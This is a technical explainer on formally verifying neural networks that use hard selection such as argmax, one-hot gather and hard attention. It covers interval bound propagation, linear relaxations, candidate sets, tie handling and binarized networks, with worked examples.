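# Formal verification of neural networks that use discrete selection operations

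## How bound-propagation verifiers work and what hard selection is

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in some set. Testing can find failures but cannot rule them out, because it leaves some inputs unchecked. Verifiers often work by bounding. They go through the network one operation at a time, computing a range guaranteed to contain each value, until they have a range for the output. If every value in the output range is acceptable, the network behaves as intended on the whole input set.

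Most operations in common networks are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in their input makes only a small change in their output. With hard selection, a network computes a list of scores, picks the position with the highest score and passes on only what that position holds. When two scores are close, a tiny change can switch the pick, and everything computed from it may change too. A bounding verifier can certify such a network only if it has a valid way to bound the pick.

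### The verification problem

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines the task as deciding whether a network f satisfies a property P for every input x in a set C. The input set is usually a box, such as all inputs that differ from a given input x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate. The property usually reduces to f(x) > 0, where f(x) is a single number, because a linear condition on the outputs can be added to the network as another linear layer.

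The standard example is a classifier that should keep its label under small disturbances. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write this as a condition on an argmax, the index of the largest entry. For every x in the box, the class with the highest output score must be the correct class y. They then restate the condition using differences between scores. The label holds if f(x)[y] − f(x)[i] is positive for every other class i, so the verifier only has to find how small these differences can get. The argmax can be removed this way because nothing comes after it, so this simplification isn't available for a network that selects in the middle and goes on computing with the result.

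A verifier can return three answers. "Proved" means that the property holds on all of C. "Counterexample" comes with a concrete input from C that breaks the property. "Unknown" means that the verifier could do neither with its method or within its time limit. A sound verifier never returns "proved" for a false property. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns "proved" or "counterexample". Deciding even simple properties is an NP-complete problem, as Kaulen and colleagues note, so in the hardest cases the running time of every known complete method grows extremely fast with the size of the network. Fast verifiers therefore compute only a lower bound on the smallest value of f over C. If the bound is positive, the property holds, but if it is negative, the property may still hold because the bound may be too loose.

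### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to get such a bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps one lower and one upper bound for every value in the network. Two formulas cover a large class of networks. Take first an affine layer z = Wx + b, that is, a multiplication by a weight matrix W and the addition of a constant vector b, and let l and u be the lower and upper bounds on x. Split W into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻. Then

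lower bound of z = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper bound of z = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

The split is necessary because a negative weight turns the largest input into the smallest contribution. The other formula is for ReLU, the function max(0, z) that sets negative numbers to zero. ReLU never decreases, so the verifier applies it to both ends, and [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, give both formulas in this form and note that each step is fast but loses the correlations between values.

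A network with three neurons is enough to see the loss. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and computes

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

IBP gives [−2, 2] for z₁ and z₂, [0, 2] for h₁ and h₂, and [0, 4] for y. The true maximum of y is 2. Reaching 4 would require z₁ and z₂ to both equal 2, so x₂ would have to be 1 and −1 at once. IBP does not track that both neurons depend on the same x₂, so it adds two worst cases that cannot occur together. It therefore returns "unknown" for the property y < 3.5, even though the property is true.

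Although IBP bounds are relatively loose, Kaulen and colleagues report that, "perhaps surprisingly", the best current methods for training networks to be verifiable rely on them.

### Linear relaxation and backward substitution

A tighter method keeps the dependence on the inputs by bounding each operation with linear functions in place of constants. An affine layer is already linear, so it needs no approximation. ReLU needs one only if its input can take both signs. If l ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z, and if u ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) = 0. In both cases the neuron is stable. If l < 0 < u, it is unstable, and two lines enclose it:

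αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1

The upper line runs through the two endpoints of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin with slope α, and any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. Some verifiers tune α by gradient descent to tighten the final bound.

The verifier then starts at the output and replaces each value by its linear bound in terms of earlier values, until only the inputs remain. This is backward substitution. In the small network l = −2 and u = 2 for both hidden neurons, so the upper line is z/2 + 1, and

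y = h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1)

= (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2

= x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which captures the correlation that IBP lost. The bound of 3 is still above the true maximum of 2, but it is low enough to prove y < 3.5. As with intervals, the sign of each coefficient determines which bound to use. If the output were h₁ − h₂, an upper bound on y would need the upper line for h₁ and the lower line for h₂.

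*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives a slightly larger example, with two inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each. The true output range is about [−33, 18.9]. IBP gives [−56, 32], and CROWN, a widely used form of backward substitution, gives about [−42, 24.3] with α fixed at 0. Linear relaxation removes much of the error here, but it still leaves about nine units of slack at the lower end after only two layers of ReLUs.

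CROWN and the closely related DeepPoly belong to a family of methods called LiRPA (linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis). These methods all need lower and upper bounds, l and u, on each unstable neuron's input to construct its bounding lines. The bounds can come from a quick IBP pass or from running backward substitution on each hidden neuron as if it were the output, which takes more computation but gives tighter lines.

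### One bounding rule for every operation

This approach also works for networks that are not a plain stack of layers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, treats a model as a computation graph. Each node is an input, a constant or an elementary operation such as an addition, a matrix product or a ReLU. Each edge carries the result of one operation to the next, and the graph has no loops. The verifier visits the operations in order and looks up a bounding rule for each, which turns bounds on the operation's inputs into bounds on its output. If every rule is sound, the bound on the whole graph is sound, so a new architecture does not need a new proof.

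Multiplication of two values that both vary is a rule worth having in full, because attention multiplies weights by values. For x in [a, b] and y in [c, d], Li and colleagues use the McCormick envelopes, two linear lower bounds and two linear upper bounds:

xy ≥ cx + ay − ac and xy ≥ dx + by − bd

xy ≤ cx + by − bc and xy ≤ dx + ay − ad

The verifier may use either bound from each pair, or a weighted average of the two. If one factor is constant, the product is linear and the rule is exact. The rule can therefore be loose only when both factors are perturbed, meaning that they can change as the input ranges over C.

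Because of this modularity, one missing rule can block the whole proof. Le and colleagues had this problem with a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. Its decoder used a variant of ReLU with a learned slope for negative numbers, and a kind of convolution that enlarges images, and existing verifiers supported neither. Swapping the activation for plain ReLU would have reduced image quality by up to two decibels, so they derived a linear relaxation for it instead. They replaced the convolution with a restricted form built from supported operations and retrained the network, which reduced image quality by at most 0.35 decibels. The two options for any unsupported operation are to write a sound rule for it or to rebuild the model from operations that already have one. Both were fairly easy here because the missing operations were continuous and similar to supported ones.

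### What branch and bound adds

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. For the same small network, the stricter property y < 2.5 is true, but linear relaxation only gives y ≤ 3. Suppose the verifier splits the range of x₁ at 0. On the half with x₁ ≤ 0, both z₁ and z₂ lie in [−2, 1], the upper lines become (z + 2)/3, and the bound on y falls to about 1.33. The other half gives about 2.67, which is still too high. Splitting that half at x₁ = 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4. The bounds on all three pieces are now below 2.5, which proves the property.

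A verifier can also split on neurons. Each unstable ReLU divides the inputs into those that make z negative and those that do not, and the ReLU is linear within each case. The small network has four sign patterns, in which y equals 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0. Each of these is at most 2 over the box, so checking the four cases proves that y is at most 2. The number of patterns doubles with each unstable neuron, so a verifier should split only where the tighter bounds justify the extra cases.

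Xu and colleagues found that this second kind of splitting can produce contradictory combinations of signs, which no input satisfies, and that bound propagation alone may not detect the contradiction. It can then return a negative bound for an empty case, with nothing left to split. Their verifier uses a linear programming solver to check whether such cases are feasible, but only when necessary, because the solver is far slower than bound propagation on a graphics processor. Without this check, the search is still sound but not complete.

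Bounds can prove a property but can't disprove it, so counterexamples come from a separate search. Li and colleagues run this search first, using gradient descent from many starting points inside the box to look for an input that violates the property. For the false property y < 1.5, it could return x = (1, 1), where y = 2. If the search fails, α,β-CROWN tries a single pass of bound propagation, then branch and bound until time runs out.

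### Argmax, one-hot vectors, gather and attention

Hard selection adds a handful of operations to the graph. All of them start from a list of scores s = (s₁, …, sₙ).

Argmax returns the index of the largest score. Two scores may tie, so Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines it as a set:

argmax(s) = {i : sᵢ = max(s)}

A network that must select a single index k needs a rule for breaking ties. A common rule is to take the smallest index that attains the maximum score, k = min argmax(s).

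One-hot encoding turns the index k into a vector with a 1 at position k and 0 everywhere else. Gather takes a table V with rows v₁, …, vₙ and returns the row at the given index, gather(V, k) = vₖ. Multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives the same row, since every other row meets a zero:

one-hot(k)·V = 0·v₁ + … + 1·vₖ + … + 0·vₙ = vₖ

A model may therefore contain either form. Both compute the same function, but with different nodes in the computation graph.

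Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, moves information between the positions of a sequence. For a given position it compares a query vector q with a key vector kᵢ at each position i, and the score sᵢ is their dot product, usually divided by a constant. Softmax attention converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and returns the weighted average of the value vectors:

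pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

output = p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ

Hard attention puts all the weight on the highest score. Bollig distinguishes two versions, which differ in how they handle ties. Leftmost-hard attention gives weight 1 to the first of the tied positions, and average-hard attention divides the weight equally among them. For the scores (3, 7, 4, 7), the weights are (0, 1, 0, 0) under the leftmost rule and (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) under the averaging rule.

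One small example will serve from here on. The scores are (2.4, 0.5, 1.8) and the values are the plain numbers (10, −50, 12).

| Step | Hard attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| Selected index | 1 | none |
| Weights | (1, 0, 0) | about (0.59, 0.09, 0.32) |
| Output | 10 | about 5.4 |

The two outputs differ a good deal because softmax gives the second position 9 per cent of the weight, and 9 per cent of −50 pulls the average down by more than 4. Hard attention ignores the −50. The score margin, the winning score minus the runner-up, is 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6.

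As the third score rises, the output of softmax attention changes gradually, but the output of hard attention stays at exactly 10 until the score reaches 2.4. At that tie, the leftmost rule still returns 10, while the averaging rule returns 11, which is not in the table of values. Just above the tie, both rules return 12. A verifier that assumed the wrong tie rule could therefore certify a false property, but only if the input set allows an exact tie.

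### Who builds models on hard selection

Theorists who study what transformers can compute in principle use hard attention because it is easier to reason about than softmax. The main practical case is the Transformer Program, which *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced to get models that people can read. A Transformer Program is a transformer trained on data under constraints strict enough that a fixed procedure can afterwards translate it into an equivalent Python program. Tracr, an earlier compiler, works in the opposite direction, turning programs written in RASP, a language for describing transformer operations (Weiss et al., 2021), into transformer weights.

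One constraint on a Transformer Program is that it must store each variable separately. A standard transformer keeps a vector at each position, and every layer adds its result to that vector, which mixes different pieces of information together. In a Transformer Program, the vector is divided into blocks, each holding one named variable as a one-hot vector of length k, where k is the number of values the variable can take. The vector starts with two variables, the token (the word or symbol at that position) and the position itself. Every attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and writes its result into a new block. With L layers of H heads each, the final vector has length (2 + L × H) × k.

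The other constraint concerns the heads. Each head has a predicate matrix, a k × k table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row, which names for every query value the one key value that it matches. Comparing all positions with all positions gives a score matrix S, in which the entry Sᵢⱼ is 1 if position j matches what position i is looking for and 0 otherwise. Row i of the attention pattern is then

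Aᵢ = One-hot(argmaxⱼ Sᵢⱼ)

so each position reads from exactly one other position, or from itself. Friedman and colleagues need this restriction to keep the model readable. An average of two different one-hot vectors is no longer one-hot, and the output would stop being a variable with a definite value.

Ties are common here because every score is 0 or 1, whereas they would be rare with real-valued scores. If several positions match, the head selects the closest one. If none match, it selects the marker at the start of the sequence. Any verifier for these models must reproduce this rule exactly, and neither of Bollig's two versions of hard attention can substitute for it.

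For example, Friedman and colleagues trained a program with two heads on sequences of alternating letters and digits, where the task is to recall which digit followed a given letter earlier in the sequence. In the sequence a, 1, b, 2, a, the first head matches each position with the one before it and copies the token there, so the position of the 1 now also stores "a" and the position of the 2 also stores "b". At the final a, the second head selects the position whose stored letter is "a", which is the position of the 1, and copies the token there to give the answer, 1.

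Some parts of a Transformer Program do not perform selection. Certain attention heads count by adding up a number over all matching positions, which yields an integer within known limits. The feed-forward layers are lookup tables that map a few input variables to one new variable.

Gradient descent can't train such a model directly, because argmax returns the same index until a different input becomes the largest, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. Friedman and colleagues therefore train with the Gumbel-Softmax, a randomised softmax whose samples approach one-hot vectors as a temperature parameter goes to zero. They lower the temperature during training, then take the most likely discrete weights and restore the real argmax. A proof about the soft model used in training would not necessarily hold for the final discrete model.

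They tested the method on the recall task, algorithmic problems such as sorting, and language tasks such as finding names in text, and reported results on par with standard transformers of comparable size. The resulting Python code computes the same function as the network, and a programmer can step through it with an ordinary debugger. The program still has to be verified, but having it in this form allows a second way to do so, using exact solvers that analyze program logic.

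### Two kinds of property

People ask for two different guarantees about such models. One is robustness to small continuous perturbations, as in the classifier example, which means that the answer cannot change when each coordinate of a given input moves by up to ε. This suits pixels, sensor readings and other quantities that vary by small amounts. IBP and linear relaxation were designed for this kind of guarantee, since the perturbed inputs form a box and both methods take a box as input.

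The other guarantee is correctness on every input from a finite set of token sequences, for instance that a sorting model sorts every list of eight symbols. Nothing lies between two tokens, so a small ε has no natural meaning. Bollig's work comes closest to this setting. He treats transformers as classifiers of strings over a finite alphabet, and remarks that there has so far been little work on verifying transformers. An alphabet of eight symbols gives 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, sequences of length eight, and a computer can try them all. At length sixteen there are about 280 trillion, which is too many to try in practice.

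A bound-propagation verifier can still try to prove the second kind of property by enclosing the tokens in a box. For example, the one-hot vectors for eight symbols all lie in the box [0, 1]^8, so anything proved for the box holds for the tokens. But the box also contains points that are not tokens, such as the all-zeros vector or an even blend of two symbols. Covering these points makes the bounds looser, and a violation found at one of them is not a counterexample to the original property.

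## Bounding argmax

### Why a classifier's argmax needs no rule

Classifiers end in an argmax, yet verifiers certify them without any bounding rule for it, because they check the score differences sᵢ − sⱼ instead, as in the condition from Kaulen and colleagues. (Exact ties come later.) These differences are linear in the scores. The scores usually come from an affine layer s = Wh + b, so the verifier can build the subtraction into that layer:

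sᵢ − sⱼ = (Wᵢ − Wⱼ)h + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

where Wᵢ is the i-th row of W. A classifier with ten classes becomes a network with nine outputs, and the property holds if all nine have positive lower bounds.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) poses the general problem as maximizing a weighted sum of the outputs over the input set. To compare two classes, the verifier gives the rival weight 1, the expected winner weight −1 and every other class weight 0, and checks that the maximum is below 0. This check needs only the sign of the maximum, so *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) stops the solver as soon as the sign is known.

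VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, specifies the same property by describing its counterexamples, under rules set out in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021). For robustness, the specification is a list of alternatives, each with a different wrong class scoring highest. A tool proves the property by showing that no input in the set satisfies any of these alternatives.

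### When the network goes on to use the index

Score differences are enough only if the property is about the index itself. Suppose hard attention selects from the values (10, −50, 12), and small changes in the input can make either the first or the third position win, but not the second. The output is then 10 or 12, so the property "the output is at least 9" holds. A verifier that can only prove that position 1 always wins will fail here, because position 3 can also win. The failed proof does not show whether the other possible output is 12, which satisfies the property, or −50, which violates it.

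Controllers raise the same difficulty. Bollig points out that a neural network often works inside a larger system, where it chooses an action in each state. One example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) uses it as a benchmark. Its networks take five inputs, produce five outputs and advise the aircraft on horizontal maneuvers. Comparing scores is enough to verify that the network never advises a particular turn in a particular situation. To verify that two aircraft stay apart for the next minute, the verifier also has to follow every turn that the network might choose, because each turn changes where the aircraft are, and their new positions become the next input.

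In both cases the verifier needs the set of all indices that could win.

### The candidate set

Suppose the verifier already has an interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] for every score. If some rival j has lⱼ > uᵢ, then

sᵢ ≤ uᵢ < lⱼ ≤ sⱼ

for every input in the set, so i never wins. Index i therefore stays in the candidate set only if its upper bound reaches every rival's lower bound. Since uᵢ is never below i's own lower bound, one comparison with the highest lower bound is enough:

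i is a candidate if uᵢ ≥ max(l₁, …, lₙ)

In the running example, let the scores vary around (2.4, 0.5, 1.8) within these intervals:

| Index | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound at least 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | yes |

The highest lower bound is 2, so the candidate set is {1, 3}. The second position, which holds the −50, can't win.

The rule takes two passes over the scores, one to find the highest lower bound and one to compare each upper bound with it. It never returns an empty set, because the index with the highest lower bound always remains. If that is the only index left, the selection is stable, and the verifier can treat the argmax as a constant. Otherwise, the selection is contested.

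When the scores can vary independently within their intervals, the rule is also exact up to ties. If the rule keeps candidate i, setting sᵢ to its upper bound and every other score to its lower bound makes i win or tie. In the example, the scores (2, 0, 2.5) make the third position win.

A similar count works for networks that keep several winners, such as mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to the k sub-networks with the highest scores. Index i can be among the top k only if fewer than k rivals have lower bounds above uᵢ. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives the corresponding condition for stability: the decision, or the top-k route, cannot change if the bounds on the scores fit inside the decision margin. For a single winner, if no score moves by more than r, a margin above 2r is enough, since the winner can lose r while the runner-up gains r. The margin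 of 0.6 in the running example is therefore enough for any r below 0.3.

### Removing false candidates

Scores in a real network rarely vary independently, since they all depend on the same input. Take

s₁ = x + 1 and s₂ = x, with x in [0, 10]

The intervals are [1, 11] for s₁ and [0, 10] for s₂, and because they overlap, the interval rule keeps both indices. But s₁ − s₂ = 1 for every x, so index 2 is never the argmax. The interval rule fails to exclude it because it in effect compares s₁ at x = 0 with s₂ at x = 10.

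The remedy is to bound the difference between two scores directly, as verifiers do at the output of a classifier. The verifier starts backward substitution from sⱼ − sᵢ, and terms that the two scores share cancel on the way back to the inputs. If the lower bound on sⱼ − sᵢ is positive for any j, the verifier removes i from the candidate set.

With n scores there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so checking all of them can be slow. Applying the interval rule first and computing differences only among the remaining candidates takes less computation. If the intervals leave 4 of 100 positions, this requires 12 differences instead of 9,900. The shortcut may keep a false candidate that only a comparison with a discarded index would have eliminated, but keeping extra candidates is still sound.

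Pairwise differences can also miss candidates that no single rival always beats. Let x range over [−1, 1] and take

s₁ = x, s₂ = −x, s₃ = −0.1

Suppose the scores are s₁ = x, s₂ = −x and s₃ = −0.1. Index 3 never has the highest score, because one of x and −x is always at least 0. Bounding s₃ − s₁ and s₃ − s₂ separately does not rule it out, since s₃ exceeds s₁ when x = −1 and exceeds s₂ when x = 1. The verifier can rule it out by comparing s₃ with the average of s₁ and s₂, which is always 0. The larger of the two scores is at least their average, so it always exceeds −0.1. A linear programming solver finds such averages automatically when it checks whether any x satisfies both s₃ ≥ s₁ and s₃ ≥ s₂. If the scores are not linear in the input, the solver uses a linear relaxation, which may keep an index that never has the highest score but never discards one that can.

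### Max is continuous and argmax is not

Many verifiers support max, and it would be natural to expect argmax to come with it. Image networks use max in pooling layers, which replace a small group of values by the largest. Interval bounds for max are simple: the lower bound is the largest of the lower bounds, and the upper bound is the largest of the upper bounds. In the running example the maximum lies in [2, 3]. A verifier can even treat max as a combination of operations that it already supports, because, as Bollig shows, a small ReLU network computes it exactly:

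max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂

Linear relaxations of max take more choices. Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, remark that there is no agreed standard one. If a single score's lower bound exceeds every rival's upper bound, they replace the max by that score, which is exact. Otherwise they bound the max m below by each score and above by up to three linear functions. For the intervals of the running example these upper bounds reduce to two:

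m ≤ s₁ + (s₃ − 1)/3

m ≤ 1.5 + s₁/2

For the scores (2.4, 0.5, 1.8), the true maximum is 2.4. The two upper bounds are about 2.67 and 2.7, while DeepPoly uses the constant 3. Ostrovsky and colleagues used this approach on a toy network with two max operations and lowered the upper bound on its output from 7 to 6.5.

All these errors shrink as the input set shrinks. If every score interval has width at most w, so does the interval for the maximum. This is possible because max is continuous. Two scores are equal where they cross, so the maximum doesn't jump when it switches from one to the other. The argmax, however, jumps from 1 to 3 as s₃ rises past s₁. A ReLU network can't compute argmax exactly, because every ReLU network is continuous.

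### The step function and its convex hull

The jump is easiest to study with two candidates. Since index 2 has dropped out of the running example, the winner depends only on the sign of d = s₁ − s₃. The weight that hard attention puts on position 1 is the step function

step(d) = 1 if d ≥ 0, and 0 if d < 0

where the leftmost rule gives the tie at d = 0 to position 1. If the verifier knows that d lies in [l, u], then the weight is always 1 if l ≥ 0 and always 0 if u < 0. If l < 0 and u is exactly 0, the weight is 1 at that endpoint and 0 everywhere else, so the verifier must still allow both values. The main case is l < 0 < u.

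For that case, the tightest linear bounds come from the convex hull of the function's graph, which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) proves that the closed convex hull is the optimal convex relaxation for any bounded activation function, so the result covers functions with jumps.

To find the upper edge, note that the graph contains the points (l, 0) and (0, 1). A convex region that contains two points also contains the line segment between them, so no valid upper bound can go below the segment from (l, 0) to (0, 1). To the right of 0 the function is already at its maximum of 1. The upper edge is therefore

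upper bound = min(1, 1 + d/|l|)

The lower edge works the same way from the other side. Just to the left of 0 the function is 0, and at u it is 1, so no valid lower bound can rise above the segment from (0, 0) to (u, 1):

lower bound = max(0, d/u)

Antal and colleagues give these four lines for a step with any threshold and any two levels, and note that the resulting trapezoid is the tightest over-approximation of this kind.

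In the running example, d lies between 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and 3 − 1 = 2. At the original scores, d is 0.6 and the true weight on position 1 is 1, but the relaxation allows any weight from 0.3 to 1.

The relaxation is loosest at d = 0, where the upper bound is 1 and the lower bound is 0. This gap does not depend on l or u. For ReLU, the convex hull is a triangle, which many verifiers use and which Tjandraatmadja and colleagues set out to improve on. Its gap at 0 is −ul/(u − l). The table compares the two gaps for intervals symmetric around 0.

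| Interval | Gap at 0 for ReLU | Gap at 0 for the step |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 1 |
| [−0.1, 0.1] | 0.05 | 1 |
| [−0.01, 0.01] | 0.005 | 1 |

A better convex relaxation would not help. The graph has points arbitrarily close to d = 0 with a weight of 0 and others just as close with a weight of 1, so any closed convex region that contains the graph must include every weight between 0 and 1 at d = 0.

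Shrinking the input set therefore helps with argmax only where it removes the tie. If a verifier cuts the inputs into smaller boxes, the weights are exact in boxes that exclude the tie, but the gap remains 1 in boxes that contain it. Splitting into the cases d < 0 and d ≥ 0 instead makes the step constant in each case.

Narrow intervals also make the sloped lines very steep. For [−0.001, 0.001], the slope is 1,000, and backward substitution multiplies every earlier coefficient and any looseness in the earlier bounds by that slope. The constant bounds 0 and 1 may then give a better final bound than the sloped lines, even though the sloped lines are tighter locally.

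With more than two candidates, the verifier can use one step for each rival. Let tᵢⱼ be 1 if i beats j and 0 otherwise, and let i have m rivals. The weight pᵢ on position i is 1 only if i beats all of them, which gives

pᵢ ≤ tᵢⱼ for every rival j

pᵢ ≥ (sum of all tᵢⱼ) − (m − 1)

together with pᵢ ≥ 0. Replacing each tᵢⱼ by its convex hull turns this into a sound linear relaxation of the one-hot weights. It is looser than the relaxation of a single step, because the lower bound adds up the errors of all m comparisons.

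### Ties

The candidate rule keeps index i if uᵢ is at least the highest lower bound, because an index that only ties for the highest score may still be selected. For example, suppose s₁ lies in [2, 3] and s₂ in [0, 2]. Index 2 can at best tie with index 1, when both scores equal 2. The candidate set is {1} if the network selects the leftmost tied index, and {1, 2} if it selects the last. A verifier that does not know the tie rule must keep both indices. A verifier that models the leftmost rule exactly can require uᵢ > lⱼ for every rival j to the left of i, and uᵢ ≥ lⱼ for every rival to the right.

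It is easy to make mistakes at interval endpoints. Antal and colleagues define their step function to take the upper level at the threshold. But their over-approximate rule, as printed, assigns the lower level to any interval whose upper endpoint is the threshold, so it misses the upper level at that point. A verifier that followed the rule literally could certify a false property if the input set reached the threshold exactly.

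Ties are easier to treat cautiously at a classifier's output. Ostrovsky and colleagues count a tie between the correct class and the target class as a violation. This is sound under any tie-breaking rule and, at worst, rejects a network that would have resolved the tie correctly.

Leaving ties open loses little precision when scores are real numbers that are seldom equal, but much more when they are integers. In a Transformer Program, every attention score is 0 or 1 and the head selects the closest match. Suppose that, from position 5, the token at position 4 certainly matches, the tokens at positions 1 and 2 may match, and the others do not. If the verifier leaves ties open, the candidate set is {1, 2, 4}, because all three can have a score of 1. Under the actual rule it is {4}, because positions 1 and 2 are farther away and can't be selected whether they match or not.

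One way to build this rule into ordinary argmax is to subtract a small distance penalty from each score, so that with n positions, Sᵢⱼ becomes Sᵢⱼ − |i − j|/n. The penalty is below 1, so a match still scores higher than a non-match, and the closest match scores highest. Two matches at equal distances on either side would still tie, and defaulting to the start of the sequence when nothing matches needs a separate case.

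Floating-point rounding can create ties between scores that differ in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 2.4 are about 0.00000024 apart, so 2.4 and 2.4000001 round to the same number. A proof in exact arithmetic would show that argmax selects the second score, but the running network computes a tie and may select the first. In a continuous network, a rounding error of this size usually changes the output by a similarly small amount, but an argmax can turn it into a much larger change by selecting a completely different value.

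A verifier can allow for this by widening the score intervals. If rounding changes each score by at most r, it keeps every index with

uᵢ ≥ max(l₁, …, lₙ) − 2r

Few tools have tracked rounding this carefully. Of the twelve that Bak and colleagues list for the 2021 competition, only ERAN is described as fully sound in floating-point arithmetic, and its guarantee does not cover the external linear programming solver. Such tracking can make the computation up to 64 times slower than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

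### How verifiers bound the sign function

The closest case that researchers have studied in depth is the binarized neural network, whose weights and activations take only the values −1 and 1. Such networks need little memory and run fast on small devices. Their activation function is the sign function, sign(b) = 2·step(b) − 1, which jumps at the same point as the step function, but by 2 instead of 1.

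Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, added sign to Marabou, a verifier based on SMT solving, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and numerical constraints. For an input b in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, they bound f = sign(b) by the four sides of a trapezoid:

−1 ≤ f ≤ 1

f ≤ 1 − 2b/l

f ≥ 2b/u − 1

These are the bounds on the step after the change of levels. A linear programming solver can use all four at once. To compute bounds faster, Amir and colleagues keep only the two sloped lines, one above and one below, and pass them through the network symbolically. These two lines enclose a larger region than all four bounds do. For b in [−2, 4], the upper line is b + 1, which reaches 5 at b = 4, although the sign is never more than 1.

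Their small example shows how much each method recovers. The input x lies in [−1, 1], and the network computes

b₁ = 3x + 1 and b₂ = −4x + 2

y = sign(b₁) + sign(b₂)

Both b₁ and b₂ can take either sign, but b₁ is negative only when x < −1/3 and b₂ only when x > 1/2. They are therefore never both negative, so the true minimum of y is 0.

| Method | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −2 |
| Sloped lines only | −1 |
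| Full trapezoids with a linear programming solver | −8/9 |
| Splitting on the sign of b₁ | 0 |

The trapezoids remove more than half of the interval error, but they are too loose to prove even that y > −0.5. Splitting on the sign of b₁ proves that y ≥ 0. If b₁ is negative, then x < −1/3, so b₂ is positive and y = 0. If b₁ is not negative, then y is at least 1 − 1 = 0.

Ties matter in these networks too, because a neuron that adds an even number of terms, each −1 or 1, can get a sum of exactly 0. Amir and colleagues define sign(0) as 1. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) defines the sign as x/|x| only for x ≠ 0 and the output argmax as a set, so it doesn't specify how to resolve a zero sum or a tie between outputs. A proof that assumes one convention may not hold for a network that uses another.

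The strict inequality at the jump causes a further problem, because linear programming solvers accept "at most" constraints but not "less than" constraints. Amir and colleagues therefore require b ≤ −ε in the negative case, for a small positive ε. Values between −ε and 0 then belong to neither case, and they claim soundness and completeness only if ε is small enough. Using b ≤ 0 instead would cover every value, but it would allow the sign to be −1 at b = 0 and could produce false counterexamples.

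Amir and colleagues tested the method on 500 robustness queries for a binarized network that reads handwritten digits. With all features on, Marabou solved 458 queries within 5,000 seconds each. It solved only 218 when they replaced their sign-splitting strategy with Marabou's default of halving the input ranges. Turning off either the trapezoid relaxation or the symbolic bounds slightly improved the overall result, although each technique helped on some queries.

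They then turned both relaxations off for a second network, an XNOR-Net, which mixes binarized and ordinary layers. Marabou solved 203 of 300 queries on it. It proved robustness in 138, taking about nine seconds on average, and found counterexamples in the other 65, averaging about 22 minutes. The networks were small, and the authors had not yet explained why the relaxations helped so little. But a relaxation with a fixed gap at every contested sign would be expected to help less than splitting, which removes the gap.

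Exact methods of this kind are slower than bound propagation. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that bound-propagation tools scale to much larger and more general networks, but that tools in the annual competitions have repeatedly returned wrong answers. Its solver for binarized networks therefore produces, with each answer, a proof that a separate program can check.

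## Carrying the selected index: one-hot encoding and gather

Once a verifier knows which indices can win, it has to track how the network uses the winning index to fetch something, either directly with gather or by multiplying a one-hot vector by a table. ONNX, a widely used file format for neural networks, defines *Gather* with the table and the indices as two separate inputs. The same node therefore appears in a model whether the indices are constants stored in the file or numbers that the network has just computed, although only the constants are easy to bound.

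### Gather with fixed indices

With constant indices, gather only copies. Reading positions 3, 1 and 3 of the list (v₁, v₂, v₃) gives

(g₁, g₂, g₃) = (v₃, v₁, v₃)

This is multiplication by a matrix of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row, here (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The affine formula from interval bound propagation applies. Because no matrix entry is negative, the output's lower bounds depend only on the input's lower bounds, and its upper bounds only on the input's upper bounds. Each output gets exactly the interval of the input entry it copies.

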